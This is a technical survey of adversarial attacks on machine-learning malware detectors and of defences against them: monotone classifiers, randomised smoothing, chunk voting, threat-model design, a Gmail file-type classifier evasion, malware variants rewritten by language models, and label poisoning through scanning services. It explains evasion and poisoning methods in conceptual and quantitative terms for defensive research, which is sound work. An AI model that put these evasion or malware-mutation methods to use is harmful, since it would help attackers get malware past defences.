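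Non-negative weights give no such protection if the network compares separate "malicious" and "harmless" scores, because an attacker can add content that raises the harmless score. Fleshman and colleagues therefore used a single malware score. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, report that a public version of the non-negative MalConv was faulty because its output layer compared scores in this way. They also could not reproduce the original MalConv results. The result for the linear model is more certain because it follows from arithmetic.

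Image classifiers have the same difficulty because they compare scores for many labels. Non-negative weights gave them some protection against a weaker gradient attack, but Fleshman and colleagues report that PGD defeats the method. Malware detection is easier to protect because attackers want only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless. Developers of harmless programs have little reason to make them look malicious.

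### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

In August 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* extended this reasoning from added features to any set of permitted changes. If an attacker can turn program P into program P′ using those changes, the paper writes

P ≤ P′

The attacker can leave P unchanged, so P ≤ P. If the attacker can turn P into P′ and P′ into P″, then P ≤ P″. Some pairs of programs have no order, because the attacker cannot turn either one into the other. P ≤ P′ and P′ ≤ P can also both hold for two different programs, for example if the attacker can swap an instruction for an equivalent one and swap it back.

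Let φ be the feature mapping, f the malware score and τ the threshold at or above which the detector flags a program. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

This means no sequence of permitted changes can get a flagged program past the detector. The definition still allows a change to make the detector flag a program it had let through.

A detector is guaranteed to be robust if no permitted change lowers any feature (the feature mapping is monotone) and raising features never lowers the score (the classifier is monotone). If P ≤ P′, every feature of P′ is at least as large as the same feature of P, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). Therefore, if the score of P is at or above the threshold, the score of P′ is too.

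Histograms that record each value's share of the total also violate the condition on the mapping, as MalConv's padding did. Suppose 40 of the 100 characters of readable text in a program are the letter "e". If the attacker adds 100 characters with no "e", the letter's share falls from 40% to 20%, even though its count is still 40. EMBER, a widely used set of 2,381 features for Windows programs, includes such histograms, so a monotone classifier that uses EMBER features has no guarantee against added content.

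The paper also argues for a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a mapping to new features followed by a monotone classifier. The proof ranks programs by score and relies on the claim that a permitted change never moves a program down the ranking because the detector is robust. This does not follow, because the definition of robustness concerns only the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 2, and additions can lower a malicious app's score from 5 to 3 but no further. The detector is robust for that app because it always flags it, even though the score can fall.

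The argument does hold for the yes-or-no verdict. Let D(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 otherwise. The detector is robust exactly when no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0, which means D(P) ≤ D(P′) for every P ≤ P′. D is therefore a monotone feature, and a classifier that flags programs with D = 1 is monotone. This proves the converse for verdicts, but it does little to help a defender build a robust detector, because computing D already requires one.

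Herzog and colleagues overstate the paper's result when they cite it as showing that a monotone score is necessary for robustness to additions. They correctly note that requiring a score never to fall is stricter than requiring a malicious verdict never to change.

### Choosing features and handling substitutions

To satisfy the condition on the mapping, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses 40 features that are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of functions the program imports. It compares these with EMBER's features by running eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, and "withstood" is the share of programs for which no attack succeeded. Boosted trees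 are a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

| Model | Ranking, 40 features (%) | Withstood, 40 features (%) | Ranking, EMBER (%) | Withstood, EMBER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0 | 100 | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 | 92.7 | 73.5 |
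| Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 81.0 |

With EMBER's features, the monotone models withstood slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones, so a monotone classifier is not enough on its own. With the 40 chosen features, the monotone models withstood every attack, but so did the ordinary neural network, which has no guarantee. The attacks were therefore too weak to measure the guarantee's benefit. With the guarantee, ranking scores fell sharply, by 21 percentage points for the neural network and 16 for the boosted trees.

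Substitutions can lower feature values that additions cannot. For example, a program may be able to create files with either of two equivalent system functions, A and B. Replacing a call to A with a call to B lowers A's count by one and raises B's by one, so the count of A is not monotone. Their sum does not change, so a monotone classifier can safely use it.

The paper's ERDALT method learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It records how each change alters the features as a vector δ, such as (−1, +1). A linear layer L, with no constant term, combines the original features into new ones, and training pushes L(δ) to be at least 0 for every recorded change. For the change (−1, +1), the new features A + B and A + 2B meet this condition because they change by 0 and +1, but 2A + B fails because it changes by −1. A monotone network then classifies the program from the new features.

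If the condition holds for every δ, it also holds for any sequence of changes, because L is linear:

L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

No sequence of allowed changes can lower a new feature, so none can lower the score. The proof assumes that the attacker's changes produce a finite set of vectors and that the defender knows them all during training. These conditions are hard to meet because the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs, and how much an addition changes a histogram depends on the size of the original file. The researchers therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

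Trained with EMBER's features and 1,033 adversarial examples, ERDALT withstood attacks on 96.0% of programs and had a ranking score of 93.0%. Without the linear layer, the figures were 71.5% and 87.4%. A simpler method, which discards every feature that any attack in the examples had lowered and trains an ordinary random forest on the rest, did better on both measures. It withstood every attack and had a ranking score of 95.2%. Because the random forest is not monotone, its resistance to attack was shown only in testing.

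### Maximum pooling in MalSets

A monotone detector can lose much of its accuracy if the constraint applies to every layer. Constraining only the output layer is not enough in an ordinary network, because added features can lower that layer's inputs. Herzog and colleagues tried this output-layer constraint on a neural network that used Drebin's features, and Pierazzi's white-box insertion attack still succeeded every time. In November 2026, they published MalSets, a detector designed so that constraining only the last layer is enough.

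MalSets starts with all the strings that Drebin extracts from an app. A general-purpose text encoder converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small network turns each list into 200 non-negative numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value across all the app's strings (maximum pooling). The last layer multiplies these values by non-negative weights and adds them up to give the malware score.

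Suppose there are only two positions, and a malicious app has a single string with the values (0.9, 0.1). The attacker adds a harmless string with the values (0.2, 0.6). The maximum in each position is now (0.9, 0.6). Adding strings can raise a maximum but cannot lower it, so the evidence in the first position remains.

The last layer could still undo this protection if it had negative weights. With weights of 2 and −3, the added string would lower the score from 1.5 to 0, whereas with weights of 2 and 1 it raises the score from 1.9 to 2.4. The first layer of an ordinary network that reads zero-one vectors adds up the numbers for all the strings, so harmless strings with negative numbers can cancel evidence of malware before it reaches the last layer.

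Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on an extended release of the public Hypercube dataset, which contains 224,965 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. They used five attacks, each of which could insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code into an app. The attacks ranged from one that chose code at random to Pierazzi's white-box attack. The researchers used the inserted code's precomputed effects on an app's features instead of building the altered apps.

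None of the five attackers evaded MalSets or any other fully monotone detector. This follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly checks that the software works as designed. The white-box attack succeeded at least 96.5% of the time against the unconstrained versions in the table of F1 scores on unaltered apps.

| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained (%) | F1, monotone (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, 10,000 strings | 30.5 | 23.6 |
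| Boosted trees, 10,000 strings | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary neural network, 10,000 strings | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Text encoder and maximum pooling, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| Text encoder and maximum pooling, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets scored far higher than the other kinds of monotone detector and about the same as the ordinary neural network without the constraint. The constraint still lowered its F1 by 9.7 points, or about a fifth.

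The maximum explains only a small part of the lead. When Herzog and colleagues replaced it with a sum, F1 fell only to 36.3%. Still no attack succeeded, because each string's 200 numbers were already non-negative. MalSets also trained differently, using an optimiser and a loss that gave extra weight to malware, and it did much worse in preliminary tests with the ordinary network's training settings.

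Reading every string reduces a basic weakness of monotone detectors. If a harmless app contains every string the detector reads from a malicious app, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this affects 32% of malware when the vocabulary has 10,000 strings, 14% when it has 100,000 and 3% when the detector reads all strings. Without the text encoder, a monotone detector with maximum pooling and a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings still reached an F1 of 40.5%, slightly higher than MalSets, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to which verdicts were correct.

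The ranking of the detectors changed when altered malware entered the monthly updates. Learning from these apps reduced the white-box attacker's success against the unconstrained version of MalSets to 24.5%, but that version's F1 fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, while the F1 of MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Against an attacker who kept altering each app until the detector was unlikely to select it for labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3%. The constraint lowers F1 when there are no attacks but gives a small to moderate advantage when attacks are constant.

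### What additions leave out

The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or hide malicious features. If adding a string can never lower the score, removing one can never raise it. Removing a string may lower the score if that string supplied one of the maximum values. Herzog and colleagues write that MalSets withstands the removal of harmless features, but this is true only if those features did not contribute to the score.

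Removal is a practical concern because DroidBreaker disguises existing components as well as adding new ones, and most of its altered apps still work. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove and disguise features, but exclude such changes from their threat model. Fleshman and colleagues also exclude packing, which hides most of a program's content from the detector. They argue that a monotone detector is still useful because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort than adding content.

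An attacker might also interfere with training, which is called poisoning. If harmless apps containing malicious-looking strings enter the training data, the detector may learn to give those strings little weight. The detector would still be monotone, but it might never flag the attacker's malware in the first place. Monthly updates give an attacker repeated opportunities to try this.

### Certificates for a limited number of byte edits

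Guarantees for detectors that read raw bytes can also cover replacements and deletions, but only for changes up to a certain size. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of a change by its edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Its detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each at random, classifies every copy and takes a vote. Researchers call this approach randomised smoothing.

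Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes, and the detector deletes each byte with probability p. With probability pʳ, it deletes all r of the replaced bytes, and the attack has no effect on that copy. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the votes was for malware before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any combination of r insertions, deletions and replacements. The detector's verdict cannot change as long as the bound stays above one half.

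With a deletion probability of 99.5%, pʳ is about 0.526 for 128 edits. If the detector classified every copy of the original file as malware, it would still classify at least 52.6% of the attacked file's copies as malware. At 139 edits the bound drops below 50%, so this deletion rate can certify at most 138 edits. The detector estimates μ from a sample of copies, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

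On one collection of Windows files, Huang and colleagues certified their detector against a median of 137 edits per file, about 0.06% of the file's size. The detector classified 96.5% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. For 91% of files, its answer was correct and certified against at least 128 edits. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 edits but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. The researchers could also raise the median for malware to 582 edits, without reducing accuracy, by reducing protection for harmless files, which attackers rarely want to alter.

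Few published attacks fit within these limits. Of the attacks Huang and colleagues examined, two alter only a file's header and typically change fewer than 128 bytes. The others typically make between tens of thousands and several million edits. In tests, smoothing still lowered the success rates of some larger attacks, but the certificate does not cover them.

### Voting by chunks

An attacker who inserts a large block of content makes thousands of byte edits but may affect only one part of a file. Gibert and colleagues use this to certify much larger changes. Their detector divides a file into chunks, typically of 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malware. Because it classifies every chunk rather than a random sample, the certificate is exact.

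A single overwritten block of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where z is the chunk size and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each overwritten chunk can turn a malware vote into a harmless one, which reduces the margin between them by 2. An inserted block adds harmless votes but leaves the original votes in place, so each chunk reduces the margin by only 1. For this to work, the detector first pads each section of the file to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion does not shift the contents of all the later chunks.

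Suppose a 51,200-byte file is split into 100 chunks, and 90 vote for malware and 10 do not, a margin of 80. Overwriting up to 40 chunks cannot reverse the verdict, so the file is certified against one overwritten block of up to 19,968 bytes, or 39% of the file. For insertions the limit is 80 chunks, so it is certified against one inserted block of up to 40,448 bytes, or 79% of the file's original size.

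The chunk version of MalConv classified 96.1% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. The next table shows the share of test files that the chunk version both classified correctly and could certify.

| Size of the block (% of file) | Certified if overwritten (%) | Certified if inserted (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| 30 | 80.5 | 91.6 |
| 40 | 62.5 | 88.5 |
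| 50 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| 90 | – | 43.1 |
| 100 | – | 0.0 |

Many published insertion attacks fit within these limits. Gibert and colleagues combined several insertion methods into one attack and ran it on 500 malicious files. The chunk detector caught 85.2% of the altered files and could certify 81.6% in advance, while ordinary MalConv caught 33.0%.

In the same test, a version of MalConv with random deletion reportedly caught 66.0%, but this comparison is probably unfair. Gibert and colleagues give their deletion rate as 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9% of the bytes. At 3%, a single edit could affect 97% of the votes, so the detector could not certify any edits.

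The chunk detector's main weakness is that an attacker can usually make a program as large as they like. Once the added harmless content is as large as the original file, its chunks can outvote the original ones, and Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell sharply at that point. A monotone detector has no such limit on how much added content it can withstand.

Small edits spread across a file are also a problem. The formula counts two affected chunks for each place edited, so in the 100-chunk example, 20 tiny edits in different places use as much of the allowance as one block of 19,968 bytes. Rewriting code throughout a program, with a conventional tool or a language model, could alter nearly every chunk.

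### A radius measured in feature space

A certificate can also limit the distance between feature vectors, but this may say little about changes to files. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply randomised smoothing to EMBER's 2,381 features. Their detector makes 50 altered copies of a program's feature vector. In each copy, it sets about 20% of the groups of features to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the remaining features. After a vote, it computes a radius

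R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning verdict's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's example, σ is 0.3 and p is 0.78, which gives a radius of about 0.23 in L2 distance.

Many real changes would fall outside such a radius. If a feature is an unscaled count, adding one item changes it by 1, more than four times the radius. The certificate also does not indicate how many bytes or functions an attacker can change, because those changes have no fixed relation to distance in feature space.

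The formula does not apply to this method because its proof covers detectors that add normally distributed noise to every feature, while Giri and colleagues add noise to only a few. Suppose a classifier flags a program if one feature is at least 5, and the program's value is exactly 5. That feature is zero in 20% of copies, noisy in 8% and unchanged in 72%. The classifier flags all the unchanged copies and about half the noisy ones, so 76% of the votes are for malware. Even if this share were known exactly, the formula would give a radius of about 0.21. But if the feature is lowered by just 0.01, to 4.99, the classifier no longer flags the unchanged copies. The malware vote falls to about 4%, and the verdict changes well inside the supposedly safe radius.

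The experiments also provide little evidence of protection against real changes. Giri and colleagues altered malicious files with a program that automatically rewrites machine code. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the altered files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A large difference appeared only when they also added artificial noise to the feature vectors. With noise in 10% of the feature groups, the unprotected detector caught 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%, but the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise.

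## Specifying a threat model beyond added noise

A robustness figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which changes it covers. For added noise, a norm and a budget such as "L∞, 8/255" are enough for any researcher to work out which altered images count. Programs and emails have no such shorthand, so the researcher has to describe the attacker directly.

### Starting from the attacker's options

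In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that papers on defences took the norm ball as given and then looked for a threat that might justify it. They proposed starting instead with a real system and someone who has a reason to attack it, then asking what that person could do.

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Yet a common justification for defenses against faint noise was that an attacker might subtly alter the sign so that the car misreads it. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should accept more errors on ordinary signs in return for resistance to faint noise.

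They distinguished attackers by how freely they can choose the input. Under the strictest rule, a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original, and the researchers found no convincing real case that required this. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. An intruder whose face is in a database of banned people can wear any disguise that a guard would take for a real face. Spammers can write whatever they like as long as the message delivers the advertisement, and malware authors have similar freedom as long as the program does its job. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

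An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Defences that increase errors on unaltered inputs make this easier. The non-negative version of MalConv missed 11.2% of unaltered malicious files, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary version. If the errors are independent, an attacker with ten different malicious programs gets at least one past the non-negative version about 70% of the time (1 − 0.888¹⁰), and past the ordinary version about 25% of the time. The non-negative version is still far better against an attacker who adds content to a single program.

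Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's adversarially trained digit classifier, which had withstood many attacks within its noise budget. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit readable, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the model.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He pointed out that some errors are easier to find and repeat than others, so the total number of errors is a poor guide to security. In his view, the right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on the conditions the model will work in, including how often attackers appear.

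A short calculation shows how that balance works. Let c₀ and c₁ be the accuracy of an ordinary and a defended model on clean inputs, and r₀ and r₁ their accuracy under attack. The defended model makes fewer errors overall if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

(c₀ − c₁) / [(c₀ − c₁) + (r₁ − r₀)]

In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiment, noise training lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 84.8% and raised accuracy under noise from 0% to 30.6%. It therefore improves overall accuracy if noise attacks make up more than 19.5% of inputs. Noise training raised accuracy against warps only from 0.9% to 16.0%, so the threshold for warps is 32.9%. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in security.

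For security research, Gilmer and colleagues recommend naming at least one real system that fits the assumed attacker and explaining why any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is acceptable. They also recommend checking whether a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can, so such a result means the test missed some attacks.

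### What the NIST guidance covers

The current US guidance, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers far more than adversarial examples. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is voluntary and does not set an acceptable level of risk.

For systems that make predictions, an attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that matter for these goals. Attackers may control some of the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use, or its source code. They may also be able to query the model or choose the labels on training data.

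In this scheme, an attacker who changes pixels and one who rewrites a program have the same capability, which is control of the model's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues add that altered inputs in cybersecurity must follow the application's rules. A defender still has to work out which changes those rules allow and how much effort each would take.

The guidance recommends testing a defence against attacks designed to defeat it. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of a model's behaviour) as the most promising defences, though all three reduce accuracy or require more computing time. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition also notes a lack of reliable benchmarks and stresses that a defence should work against unforeseen attacks.

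The real attacks in the guidance support Gilmer's view of attackers. A commercial phishing detector marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not optimisation. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

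### Filling in a threat model

Combining these approaches with the constraints on real objects gives a more general form of the attack. Let z be the original object and S the whole system that processes it. The attacker looks for a change T in the transformation set such that

T(z) passes the tests for what must be preserved,
cost(T) ≤ B, and
S(T(z)) is the answer the attacker wants

where B is the most the attacker is willing to spend. The norm-ball attack is the special case in which T adds a vector d, the cost is ‖d‖, every change passes the tests, and S is the model alone.

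The next table gives these parts for one plausible attacker in each of four fields. The entries would differ for other attackers in the same field.

| | Image: pirated sports stream | Text: spam email | Network flow: botnet traffic | Malware: email attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid a copyright match | Reach the inbox | Pass as normal traffic | Pass as a harmless file |
| Object controlled | The video stream | The whole message | Packets the infected computers send, not the replies | The whole file, sometimes its source code |
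| Transformation set | Crop, resize, add a border, re-film | Insert, remove or substitute words, or rewrite | Add connections, pad or delay packets | Insert, remove, substitute or rewrite code |
| What must be preserved | Viewers can follow the match | The offer and a way to respond | Commands and data still arrive | The harmful effect |
| Test | Ask viewers | Ask readers | Run the traffic between real machines | Run both versions in isolation and compare the results |
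| Main costs | Picture quality, lost accounts | Fewer replies, blocked senders | Delay, bandwidth | Labour, computing, broken files |
| Knowledge and queries | Sees whether the stream stays up | Can send messages to own accounts | Often sees only whether a connection fails | May have a public model or scanner verdicts |
| Rest of the system | Complaints, human review | Sender and link checks | Firewalls, other monitors | Signatures, other scanners, checks on the recipient's device |
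| Return as training data | Blocked copies may become reference material | Users' spam reports may become labels | Recorded traffic may help define "normal" | Scanned files may enter malware datasets |

The suitable test depends on the transformation set. Scano's test, which checks that an altered app still makes the original's calls to system functions, suits attacks that only insert code. But *Phantomware* notes that real malware families do not always change in such small steps. A ransomware family can adopt a different technique and still encrypt the victim's files. Comparing calls could wrongly classify the new version as broken, so a test for rewritten programs should check the result of running them.

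A threat model should also state what the attacker starts with. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen program. In a 2025 study of Gmail's malware defences, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with a finished malicious file. They argue that writing malware and fooling a classifier take different skills, so different people may do them. Both assumptions can be reasonable, but a defence tested only on altered copies of known files may do worse against programs written from scratch.

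### Size and cost

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the size of a change to an image or a text. People decide the correct label, and a large change could alter that label. People also often see the input given to the model and might notice something odd.

Neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious if it does harm, whether the attacker has changed ten bytes or a thousand. A larger change also isn't necessarily easier to see. For instance, editing a comment in a web page's code doesn't change the displayed page, however long the comment is.

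Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, because the count helps compare defences. Changing a larger share of a file usually makes evasion easier, so a model that fails after a few changes is especially weak. Small changes also matter when an attacker can alter only a few bytes without breaking the file.

Money or time would often be a better measure of an attacker's budget. An attacker spends this budget on generating a change, checking that the object still works, and submitting it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone with a private copy of a scanner can easily make that many, but it is impossible on a social network that bans an account after its first prohibited upload, a case Gilmer and colleagues discuss. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an imperfect malware detector can still be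 useful if it relies on features that take a lot of money or time to change.

### Plausibility and preprocessing

Two of Pierazzi's four constraints, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, are harder than the other two to justify as requirements for every attack. Each requirement reduces the number of attacks a defender has to consider, so an unnecessary one can exclude a real threat.

Requiring plausibility makes the most sense when a person can stop the attack. A scam email works only if its reader trusts it, and analysts examined the pages that the phishing detector was unsure about. A less obvious attack may also work longer before anyone notices it. But nobody inspects the bytes of most email attachments, and viewers of a pirated stream want the attack to succeed. A threat model should therefore identify who will see the altered object and what they can do about it. If nobody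 will see it, requiring plausibility only makes the system look safer than it is.

Requiring attacks to survive preprocessing directs attention to deeper weaknesses. But a deployed system may not include that preprocessing step, and an attacker can exploit a superficial weakness until someone fixes it.

A researcher can address both concerns by testing the system with its real preprocessing, then reporting separately how many attacks survive an additional cleaning step.

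### A few bytes in Gmail's malware pipeline

Preprocessing had a large effect in the Gmail study, published in October 2025. Gmail first checks attachments for signs of known malware, then uses file-type classifiers to help decide which specialised scanner should examine each file. One of these classifiers, Magika, is a neural network that Google had released publicly. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid the right scanner by making Magika misidentify a file's type.

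The production system used the same weights as the public version, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. They tested 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When they ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing five bytes misled Magika on 90% of the files. They then tested seven common formats and changed only bytes that would not affect the file's format or function. Under this restriction, a 90% success rate required changing 13 bytes, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of changed bytes.

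Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so changing thirteen bytes alters about 0.8% of its input, even though it is a tiny fraction of a file several megabytes long. Other adversarial attacks change a similar proportion of the input.

With Google's permission, the researchers sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. To get the file past other checks, they used a method that could prevent some recipients from opening it. They confirmed harmful behaviour only for the files in this demonstration, so the 90% figure measures how often Magika made a mistake, not how often working malware reached an inbox.

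One defence against attackers who know Magika's design but not the production model's weights is to retrain the model from a different random starting point. This cut the attackers' success rate with ten-byte changes to 35%, but they could regain much of what they lost by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled them all. Another defence, adversarial training, lowered ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97% when it used changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% with 15 bytes. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time.

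The defence that Google deployed scrambles the selected bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many. A substitute model trained with a different key learns from differently scrambled bytes, so changes that fool it are less likely to fool the real model. The researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models and report that a well-resourced attacker would have to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Using more rounds made the model much less accurate.

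This protection depends on keeping the model and key secret. An attacker who obtained both, or who could query the system many times, could still succeed. Changing many bytes at random sometimes works too. Nasr and colleagues aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, a more modest goal than making it robust to every attack.

### Programs rewritten by language models

An attacker who uses a language model is not restricted to a fixed list of insertions or substitutions, because the model can write the same function in many ways. In July 2025, *LLMalMorph* described how a language model helped produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs. For several of the more complex programs, antivirus detection rates typically fell by 10–15%. The highest success rate against a machine-learning detector was 91%, although the method had not targeted that detector.

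Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much variety a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, could produce. The model repeatedly wrote a simulated data-theft program with four parts, and the researchers kept only versions that passed functional tests. Each working version cost $0.41 on average. When the researchers also asked the model to avoid its earlier designs, the cost rose to $0.73. A clustering method then failed to group at least 88% of the versions for three of the four parts.

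Yet one fixed signature detected every version, because the code connecting the parts stayed the same. If a detector caught 98% of new versions and its errors were independent, an attacker would need 50 versions on average to get one through, at a cost of about $37. Against the fixed signature, buying more of these versions would not have helped. A low price per version is therefore a threat only if the versions differ in ways that affect detection. The experiment covered detectors that read code, not those that watch what a program does.

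Research on harmless code gives further evidence of how much a rewrite can change. A code watermark is a hidden pattern in a program's names and structure that identifies where the code came from. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), five language models rewrote watermarked programs with instructions to keep the programs' behaviour identical. The watermark survived 32.8% of rewrites by GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the five, and a smaller share of rewrites by the stronger models. The researchers attribute GPT-3.5-turbo's higher figure to incomplete rewriting, not to a robust watermark.

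*RoCoMark* (2026) tests a watermark against rewrites by newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counts only rewrites that pass syntax checks and functional tests. Training on rewritten code made the watermark detector more stable, but further training on the same kind of rewrites slightly lowered its performance. The researchers suspect that it had begun to overfit those examples. Adversarial training of malware detectors has a similar weakness when attackers can make new kinds of changes.

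No defender can list every rewrite a language model might produce. A threat model can instead include any rewrite that passes specified tests and takes less than a specified amount of effort. This definition describes the attacker better, but it rules out proofs, such as the one for ERDALT, that need a complete list of changes.

### Altered files that become training data

An altered file can affect a detector after the original attack is over. Anyone can submit files to public scanning services, and many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus products. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a realistic case of poisoning in which the attacker supplies the training files but does not directly choose their labels.

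In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to influence those labels. Small changes to a file can reverse an antivirus verdict while barely affecting the features that a machine-learning detector uses. A detector trained on the altered file then learns the wrong label for programs that resemble the original. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

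The experiment used 13 antivirus engines, eight detectors and 60 target programs, half of them malicious. After training on the altered files, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the unaltered targets. The altered files for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, but combining the files for all 60 targets in one dataset would raise the share to 3.6%. Average F1 on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check would probably miss the problem. Under the strongest of six defences, the attack succeeded 82.14% of the time.

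Yang and colleagues simulated the path from a scanning service to a training set. In practice, a dataset builder might never collect the altered files, or might wait for antivirus companies to correct their verdicts. Tests on VirusTotal, a public service that combines many scanners, confirmed that small changes could get harmless programs labelled as malicious. The changes also substantially reduced the number of malicious verdicts for malware, but the researchers describe this only as a potential risk.

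Altered files can also help the defender if their labels are correct, as they did in Herzog's monthly updates. A threat model for a detector that keeps learning therefore has to state who labels new files and whether an attacker can influence the labels.
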